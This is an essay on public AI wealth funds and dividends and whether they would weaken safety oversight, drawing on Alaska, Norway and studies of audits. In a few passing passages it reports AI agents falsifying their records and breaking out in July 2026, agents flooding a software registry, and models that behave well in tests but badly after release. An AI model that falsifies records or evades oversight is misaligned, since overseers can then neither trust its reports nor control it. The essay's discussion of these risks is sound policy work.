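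In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps a company create value. He presents it as a way to avoid an American-style backlash, and cites a King's College London poll in which only 7% of the public expected the benefits of AI to be shared fairly. A fund that won over the rest might also weaken the public pressure that produces oversight.

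*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts such proposals by how much control people would have over the assets that produce their income. A basic income gives them the least, since they can only vote for politicians who tax and regulate the owners. A public wealth fund adds shareholder votes, but the state casts them on people's behalf. With universal basic capital, people own the shares and cast the votes themselves, and their dividends continue even if the company moves abroad. People would have the most control in a case Trammell and Ho imagine, where they own machines that they can switch off, much as workers can stop work by striking.

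That last idea directly addresses the leverage view, because it gives people something to withhold when nobody needs their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that it may sound cartoonish. Few people who own only a few shares in a company read its annual report, and Trammell and Ho note that a fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control than scattered individual shares would.

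In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69% supported moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Support was still 64% when the question named Sanders. In the same poll, 81% wanted the government to be able to block risky AI systems, so at least half of the respondents favoured both. But they answered before receiving any dividends, and nobody asked whether they would still want to block a system if blocking it cost them money.

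### Why owners might pay attention

A public stake could sharpen scrutiny because an owner can see more inside a company than a regulator can. A regulator has to request documents and know roughly what to ask for, while a director attends board meetings and can question managers. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a software registry with packages, and the company didn't report it. A director representing the public might have found out, but voters would still have learned nothing unless she or the commission told them.

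Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who devised the share tax that Sanders adopted, see this voice inside the companies as one of the tax's main benefits. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they are scathing about voluntary stakes, which they expect to carry no votes, and describe such deals as companies bribing Trump to stall regulation.

Ownership might also make ordinary people more attentive. In *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, a working paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, Kaznacheev (2026) argues that Alaska's oil dividend has turned residents into shareholders and "watchdogs". The Ugandan experiment gives this some support, since people demanded more from a leader after hearing that part of an oil fund was theirs. But the surveys Kaznacheev cites covered how Alaskans spend the dividend and whether it improves their lives, so they provide little evidence about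 whether Alaskans monitor anyone.

### What a safety rule would cost a dividend holder

Suppose Sanders's fund pays everyone $1,000 a year. Congress then considers a rule that would make AI companies test their models for much longer before release and would cut their profits by 20%. If share prices fall in line with profits, the fund loses $1.4 trillion and the dividend drops by $200. Today, someone who owns no AI shares would not notice the cost of such a rule. Once everyone receives the dividend, a developer could run an advertisement telling a family of four that Congress was about to take $800 a year from them.

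The dividend also gives her a fairly weak reason to want the companies to avoid disaster. If she discounts future income by 5% a year, $1,000 a year for ever is worth $20,000 to her now, and $800 a year is worth $16,000. Suppose the rule removed the risk of an accident that would wipe out the companies and her dividend with them. Counting only dividends, she would be better off with the rule only if that risk was above about 1.2% a year.

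An accident that large would also harm her in other ways. If that harm cost her another $50,000, removing even a 1% yearly risk of it would be worth about $500 a year to her, well over the $200 she gives up. A well-informed dividend holder should therefore support the rule. But she would see the $200 missing from her cheque every year, while she would have to take the $500 estimate on trust.

The conflict would grow with the industry. The fund would have to be worth about $140 trillion to pay each person $20,000 a year, and the same rule would then cost each of them $4,000. People would have the most to lose from strict rules once AI had become extremely powerful, which is also when an accident could do the most damage.

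### When the regulator's employer owns shares

The government would face a similar choice. Axios observes that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Financial Express' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*, fears it would focus on making its investment pay off. If the government had owned 5% of Anthropic in June 2026, its order blocking foreigners from two of the company's models would have reduced the value of its own shares.

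This objection is weaker than it looks for small stakes. The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21%, which is roughly like holding a 21% nonvoting share, and another 2% or 5% would not change its interests much. Amodei's taxes on AI companies would create the same conflict. A stake differs from a tax mainly because the government can hold shares in one company and not its rivals. If OpenAI handed over 5% and Anthropic refused, officials would have a reason to treat OpenAI more gently. American Action Forum expects companies to exploit this by using the government's seat on the board to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

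This may be part of the attraction for the companies. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that a fund could protect them from regulation and competition. CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that OpenAI wants government contracts. Outsiders can't be sure of the companies' motives, but a gift from a company to its regulator deserves suspicion whatever the motive.

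An agency that both collects revenue from an industry and regulates its safety may let revenue take priority. Until 2010, the US Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil and also regulated drilling safety. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers that year, the government split up the agency, and a presidential commission later concluded that the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety oversight. Sanders's commission would be separate from the agencies that regulate AI, but the president would choose the leaders of both, and Congress would write the safety laws while also deciding how to spend the fund's money.

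### What Alaskans have watched

Alaska is the closest precedent for a large public dividend. By law, at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into a fund, which invests them around the world. Governor Jay Hammond, who created the dividend, hoped that recipients would punish any politician who raided the fund. They have more or less done so. In 1999, about 83% of voters opposed letting the state use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. Kaznacheev points out that anyone who wants the money for a public programme has to explain why the programme is worth more than about $1,500 a year to every resident.

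This loyalty hurt public services after oil prices fell. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend from $2,052 to $1,022 to help pay for those services. Robyn Sundlee's 2019 account, republished by Brown University, describes what happened next. Mike Dunleavy, a Republican state senator, ran for governor in 2018 on a promise of up to $6,700 per person to make up for the cuts, without explaining clearly how the state could afford it. He won, then vetoed $444 million of state spending. He reversed some of the vetoes when opponents threatened a recall vote, but Medicaid still lost $130 million and the state university $70 million. Residents got $1,600 in 2019 because the legislature, not the governor, sets the amount.

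Sundlee, who had managed a Democratic legislator's campaign, concludes that the dividend made the race a vote on the size of a cheque. She may overstate this. She calls the result a landslide, but Dunleavy won by about 7 points in a state Trump had carried by nearly 15 two years earlier. Still, voters don't seem to have held the broken promise against him, since they re-elected him in 2022, a few weeks after receiving a dividend of $3,284.

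The dividend has also made it harder to raise taxes or balance the budget. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, and Sundlee says it is reluctant to introduce either. When oil money runs short, the state therefore tends to choose between smaller dividends and fewer services. Kaznacheev counts the lack of an income tax among the model's successes, along with low inequality. He worries more about a 2018 rule that moves about 5% of the fund's value into the state budget each year and lets legislators decide how much of it to pay out as dividends. He thinks this restored the political discretion that the fund's founders had tried to exclude.

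Alaskans have been tougher on oil companies at some times than at others. In 2007, after executives of an oil services firm admitted bribing legislators, the state sharply raised its tax on oil profits, but it cut the tax in 2013. Voters narrowly declined to reverse that cut in 2014, and in 2020 they rejected another increase by 58% to 42%. The industry heavily outspent its opponents in both campaigns and warned that higher taxes would drive away jobs and investment.

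The dividend probably wasn't the reason for these votes, although they look like fear of stopping the source of wealth. An Alaskan's cheque comes from a worldwide portfolio, so a bad year for oil companies hardly affects it, and higher oil taxes could have helped pay for a bigger one. Sanders's fund would start out holding only AI shares, so its recipients would have a much more direct reason to protect the companies than Alaskans have ever had. Alaska is better evidence that a dividend of one or two thousand dollars is enough to attract voters' attention, and that much of this attention goes to the dividend itself.

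### Norway's approach

Norway manages its oil money differently. Its fund, which now holds more than $2 trillion, invests in thousands of companies abroad and pays no personal dividend. The government spends a small part of the expected return each year through the national budget. Norwegians benefit through public services, so no candidate can win an election by promising to triple a dividend cheque. Because the fund invests abroad, a strict safety rule for Norwegian oil rigs would barely affect its value.

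Kaznacheev would rather send money directly to citizens, because he thinks public accountability suffers when governments absorb it into their budgets. He has a point, since a line in a national budget is much easier to ignore than a cheque. But Alaska's experience suggests that a cheque mostly leads people to watch how large it is, and overseeing AI requires them to care about other things.

Norway still has a conflict between owning and regulating, because the state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's main oil company. But in 2004 it moved safety regulation out of the agency that manages its oil resources, so the officials who inspect rigs are not responsible for getting the most out of the oilfields.

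### Separating votes from cheques

A public AI fund could copy Norway by selling most of its AI shares and buying a broad portfolio, but it would give up votes in the AI companies as it sold. In a critical blog post, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that Sanders's fund would lose votes even if it didn't diversify, because technology companies pay very small dividends and the fund would have to sell shares to send people money. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that a fund with a 50% stake could sell shares regularly without losing influence. That may be true for some years, but if the fund sold 5% of its shares each year and received no new ones, its stake would fall to about 30% in ten years.

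One option is to give the public veto power over AI developers without a share of their profits. In 2025 the Trump administration took a "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the government veto certain decisions but gives it no claim on profits. A similar share in each large AI developer would let a public body block a dangerous release without losing income. Amodei would achieve much the same result without shares, by letting the government block models that fail independent tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. In either case, payments to the public could come from another source.

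Where the money comes from matters a good deal. The table shows how a $1,000 payment would change if AI companies lost 20% of their value and everything else stayed the same.

| Source of the payment | New payment |
| --- | --- |
| AI shares only | $800 |
| An index fund with a third of its money in AI companies | $933 |
| A fixed sum from general taxation | $1,000 |

The second row is roughly what an ordinary American index fund would do now. Zuckerman notes that seven big technology companies, all heavy investors in AI, make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, up from just over a fifth in 2022. So a broad portfolio protects people less from a fall in AI shares than it did then. If AI came to do most of the world's work, nearly every company's profits would depend on it, and no portfolio could avoid that dependence.

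A fixed payment would break the link with AI profits most cleanly, but people would then depend on the legislature to keep paying it, which worries those who hold the leverage view. Trammell and Ho think that fear may be too fatalistic, citing the elderly among others, and a legal right to the payment would make it harder to cut. But even a guaranteed payment has to come from tax revenue. If most of that revenue came from AI companies, a rule that cut their profits would leave the government short of money for the payments, even though the amount owed to each person would stay the same.

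## Can oversight work when most citizens are not watching?

If people living on AI profits lost interest in how the developers behaved, oversight would depend on the few who kept watching. This may be less new than it sounds. Schudson (1998) argues in *Changing Concepts of Democracy* that Americans began to expect ordinary voters to study public affairs only between about 1880 and 1910. In colonial Virginia, a voter announced his choice aloud in front of the candidates, and the one he picked gave him a glass of rum punch. A century later, party workers took voters to the polls and sometimes paid them a dollar or two. Turnout was often 75 to 80%, but parties valued loyalty more than knowledge. Reformers then made voting more private and more demanding, and by the 1920s turnout had fallen below 50%.

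Schudson thinks the ideal of the informed citizen is too demanding. He proposes a "monitorial" citizen, who scans the headlines and acts when something looks wrong. He compares such citizens to parents at a swimming pool, who seem to be doing nothing but would jump up if a child got into trouble. By this standard, a comfortable public that ignored AI for months at a time could still be doing its job. But the public can't see what happens inside an AI company the way parents can see a pool.

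If most citizens are not watching, someone else has to raise the alarm, and the political scientist John Zaller thinks this is the main job of the mass media. *A New Standard of News Quality* (Zaller, 2003) adapts the idea of fire-alarm oversight to journalism and defends loud, dramatic coverage of a few urgent problems over thorough coverage of everything. His best argument is that well-informed voters mostly stick with their party, so election swings come disproportionately from the least informed, who would ignore more detailed news. A short, alarming report about an escaped AI model might reach people who would never read an audit.

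*The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing* (Bennett, 2003) replies that the news already works like a burglar alarm and that many of the alarms are false. In the early 1990s, American television showed more and more murders while the murder rate fell, and politicians responded with harsher sentencing laws. Bennett adds that some real problems set off no alarm. Journalists tend to cover an issue when officials fight over it in public, and they neglect stories that are complex or expensive to investigate. A danger inside an AI company would be both complex and expensive to investigate, and it might get little coverage if neither party had a reason to raise it.

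### Issues the public ignores

Companies also care about many decisions that would never make the news. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan and found that organised managers usually got the ones they wanted. He attributes this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to them, not to campaign donations. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, quote his conclusion that "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

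If Culpepper is right, the poor results of AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms are a poor measure of the industry's influence, because the super PACs were spending money where voters were watching. Developers may do much better in a meeting about how auditors should test a model, where their staff know more than anyone else.

An issue that few citizens follow can become prominent, but it may take years. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss learned how much its managers had earned. In 2006, campaigners launched a proposal to restrict executive pay. Despite opposition from business, 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013, more than eleven years after the collapse. A similar delay in AI oversight could span several generations of models.

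Public conflict over one issue can also leave another unscrutinised. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned loudly on immigration and culture while it continued to make deals with foreign manufacturers in private. American politicians could likewise oppose data centres in public while letting AI developers shape the rules on testing.

In a later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper puts his hope in the media, because no single company controls them and reporters want scoops. But he warns that this works only if people see the same news. If everyone gets their own version of events, a scandal may never become big enough to frighten politicians.

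### Auditors and villagers on Java

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared official audits with monitoring by citizens in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by a central government agency. Before construction began, some randomly chosen villages were told that they would certainly be audited. In others, Olken's team tried to raise attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for their spending by sending out hundreds of invitations per village, in some cases with anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated each road's actual cost, and compared it with the village's accounts.

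Guaranteeing an audit cut the share of spending that went missing from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, J-PAL's summary of the study. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but their average effect on missing spending was too small to distinguish from chance.

In villages that received only invitations to the meetings, missing spending on labour fell by 14 to 22 points, but missing spending on materials, which made up most of the cost, did not fall. Olken suspects that workers came to defend their own pay and left the materials for others to check. Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the difference, because villagers' suspicions of corruption matched the overpricing of materials better than the missing wages. This is some of the best evidence for the worry that people with an AI dividend would guard the payment and neglect safety.

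Audits had limits too. Almost 20% of the money still went missing, perhaps because auditors mostly found faults in procedure and seldom found proof of theft. Officials also gave more jobs to relatives, and family members of a project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it. An AI developer that faced strict tests for one danger might similarly take less care over another.

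The audits also depended on public attention. Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, so officials risked shame in front of their neighbours. J-PAL adds that audits worked best when officials faced an election soon. Inspection may therefore be less effective if voters stop punishing officials for what inspectors find.

In a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed Olken's data and concluded that citizen monitoring did work where villagers weren't expecting an audit. The table shows average missing spending. The second row covers villages where schools handed out the invitations, which made it harder for local officials to favour their supporters.

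| | No audit announced | Certain audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No invitations | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations through schools | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Each method worked about equally well alone, and combining them added nothing. Where people knew auditors were coming, they attended fewer meetings, spoke less and raised fewer problems. Gonzalez and colleagues think residents saw little point in trying once professionals were on the way. They found this drop in participation by dividing the experiment into small groups afterwards, so the result needs a fresh test. If it holds, good inspectors may make the public less watchful, which would matter a lot if the inspectors later lost their budget or their independence.

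Even a modest increase in inspection could change AI companies' incentives. Suppose a developer with a turnover of $20 billion could save $50 million by skipping some safety tests, and would be fined 3% of turnover, or $600 million, if inspectors found out. If the chance of being caught is 4%, the expected fine is $24 million, so the developer gains by skipping the tests. Once the chance rises above about 8%, the expected fine exceeds the savings.

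### Report cards for Ugandan clinics

The most encouraging result for citizen monitoring comes from a trial that the economists Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson began in 2004 with 50 rural clinics in Uganda. Half of the communities received report cards on their clinic and met its staff to agree on improvements. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinics more closely, and the economists estimated that deaths among young children had fallen by about a third. Their 2009 article, *Power to the People*, did much to make such schemes popular with aid donors.

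Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, tested a similar programme in 187 Ugandan health centres, starting in 2014. It did not lead citizens to monitor staff more or put more pressure on them, and on average it did not reduce child deaths. Treatment improved slightly and essential medicines ran out less often, apparently because the staff themselves responded to the programme. The improvement in treatment was nearly twice as large where the meetings were attended by local government officials, who, unlike patients, could discipline the staff. But the officials chose whether to attend, so this is only weak evidence that inspection works better than citizen pressure.

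Uganda's child mortality roughly halved between the two trials. Across six trials of such programmes in five countries, the benefits tended to be smaller where fewer children were dying to begin with. Only the 2004 trial found that citizens applied more pressure, so this pattern is weak evidence for the comfort view that people press less hard when conditions are better. In the other places where health improved, the likelier reason is that more sick people went to a clinic, and that gain shrinks once most of them already go.

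Raffler and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of pressure, and both apply to AI. Residents couldn't tell whether an empty medicine shelf was the nurse's fault or the government's, and they had no way to punish the nurse anyway. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot doesn't know whether the developer skipped a test or whether any test would have caught the problem. She can switch to a rival chatbot but has no reason to think it is safer.

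### Which AI harms would raise an alarm in time

Alarms work best when a harm appears quickly, has an obvious cause and affects people whom others believe. If a chatbot began recommending the wrong dose of a common drug, doctors and pharmacists would notice and the developer could correct the error within days. Some patients would be harmed, but the alarm would prevent most of the damage.

Victims' warnings can go unanswered for years when others don't believe them. Sorota describes how the Dutch government's automated checks on welfare benefits led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families. The families knew from the start that something was wrong, but officials had labelled them cheats, so their complaints had little effect. The government resigned over the affair in 2021, long after many of the families had fallen into debt.

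Other failures produce no victims, and so no complaints, until it is too late to prevent them. A model might behave well in tests and badly after release, or thieves might copy it without the company noticing. AI agents can also falsify their records, as some of OpenAI's did in July 2026, so even a company's staff could miss a failure. Outsiders would learn of such failures only from an employee, a tester with access to the model, or the damage itself.

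Gradual dependence is even harder to catch, because no single event would alert people to it. A hospital might let an AI system make a few more decisions each year until nobody on its staff could do the work without it. Each step could be sensible and popular. By the time something went wrong, switching the system off might kill more patients than leaving it on.

### Designs that need few watchers

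The most useful rules for hidden failures require or pay someone close to the system to report them. American aircraft operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents immediately. Since 1976, NASA has also run a confidential system for crews to report mistakes and near misses, with very little public attention. But pilots have unusually good reasons to support it, since they are on board when something goes wrong and a report can protect them from a penalty. AI developers seldom bear most of the harm their systems do, so a reporting law for them needs penalties for failing to report and a definition of reportable incidents that clearly covers near misses and breakouts like the one in July.

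Whistleblower laws can also outlast public interest, especially if they pay whistleblowers. The US False Claims Act of 1863 lets people sue companies that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered. Congress weakened these rewards in 1943, which made such suits rare, and did not restore them until 1986, after scandals over military spending. The government has since recovered more than $70 billion under the act, much of it in cases that insiders started. The law has therefore worked without mass attention, though Congress took decades to repair it after weakening it.

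California's AI law protects some employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers, but it doesn't offer them a share of any fine. An engineer whose shares in the company are worth millions may need more than this protection to come forward. And if AI agents take over much of a developer's work, fewer people will be able to see a failure and report it.

Independent testers can examine AI models without waiting for an insider to come forward. In 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, which tests models in cooperation with their developers, and the United States soon created its own. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from the names. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its new mission put more weight on national competitiveness. A testing body can thus survive while its purpose changes, and few voters probably noticed this change.

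Who pays the auditors also matters. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. The auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. The same weakness could arise in Illinois, where AI developers hire their own auditors. A state agency could assign the auditors instead, without the public needing to follow the process.

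Multi-year funding should make it harder to deprive such an agency of money. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration under laws that Congress renews every five years, and fees now supply nearly half of the agency's budget. The arrangement has lasted largely because companies want quick decisions on their drugs, but it also gives them influence over the agency's priorities.

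Guaranteed funding is little help to an agency whose own head doesn't want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau seemed even safer because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. In 2025, however, its acting director told staff to stop work and declined the next instalment of funding, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Lawsuits slowed the shutdown.

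When rules tighten automatically, regulators don't have to win a political fight each time a danger grows. A 1991 US law requires bank regulators to impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls below set levels. The law has survived several changes of government. But a bank's reported capital often falls only after the bank is in trouble, so the rules did not prevent heavy losses after 2008.

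The European Union presumes that any AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Computation is easier to check than a model's abilities, but it becomes a worse guide to risk as developers learn to do more with less of it. Some developers have set thresholds based on abilities. Anthropic, for example, tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that a new model would help people make weapons. But a company can rewrite its own policy. A legal threshold would be harder to remove, though the European Commission can adjust the 10²⁵ figure without a new law.

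### When the institutions themselves need defending

All of these designs need political support, and the American examples show how institutions can lose it. No design makes an institution safe from a determined government, but some attacks are easier to notice than others. Repealing a law takes a recorded vote, which journalists and opponents can publicize, while a government may be able to weaken an agency just by leaving its senior posts empty.

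Legislators can make a regulator's neglect more visible. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 sets deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency and lets people sue when the agency fails to do something the law requires. An AI law could likewise require a regulator to examine every model above a certain threshold before release and publish the results, and let people sue if it didn't. One well-funded campaign group could enforce such a law while everyone else ignored it, although courts are slow and a new model may be in use within weeks.

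The Environmental Protection Agency also shows that a weakened institution can recover. In the early 1980s its head, Anne Gorsuch, cut its budget and enforcement. Most Americans probably weren't following the agency's finances, but they cared about toxic waste, and a scandal over the agency's handling of it forced her to resign in 1983. Her successor rebuilt much of what she had cut. This is close to what Schudson hopes for, but it depended on a danger that people could picture near their own homes. Such a danger may be missing when an AI agency stops testing models.

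Organised groups can defend an institution when the public isn't interested. Culpepper notes that powerful Danish unions benefit from quiet politics too. Insurers would have reason to lobby for strict testing because they would have to pay for AI accidents, hospitals because they rely on the models, and auditing firms because they would earn money from the testing. But each would defend only the parts of oversight that served its interests. An auditing firm gains from more audits even if they find nothing, and an insurer loses nothing beyond the limit of its policies. For the largest disasters, no private group would have enough at stake to stand in for the public.

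The public would therefore still have to respond sometimes, and it might be out of practice. Sorota fears that people who let machines make everyday decisions will struggle to take back control when the stakes are highest. He proposes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people hear from experts and make recommendations. An Irish assembly helped bring about the 2018 referendum that ended the constitutional ban on most abortions. Because members are selected at random, an assembly doesn't depend on volunteers who already care about the subject, though people can decline to take part.

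However, assemblies are expensive, and governments can ignore them. Ireland's assembly dealt with a question that many voters already cared about, so it is weak evidence of what an assembly could achieve on a subject they didn't care about. In 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium set up a permanent citizens' council, which chooses topics for new assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. A similar council on AI would give a few dozen people each year a reason to question developers and regulators, even if most other citizens had stopped doing so.
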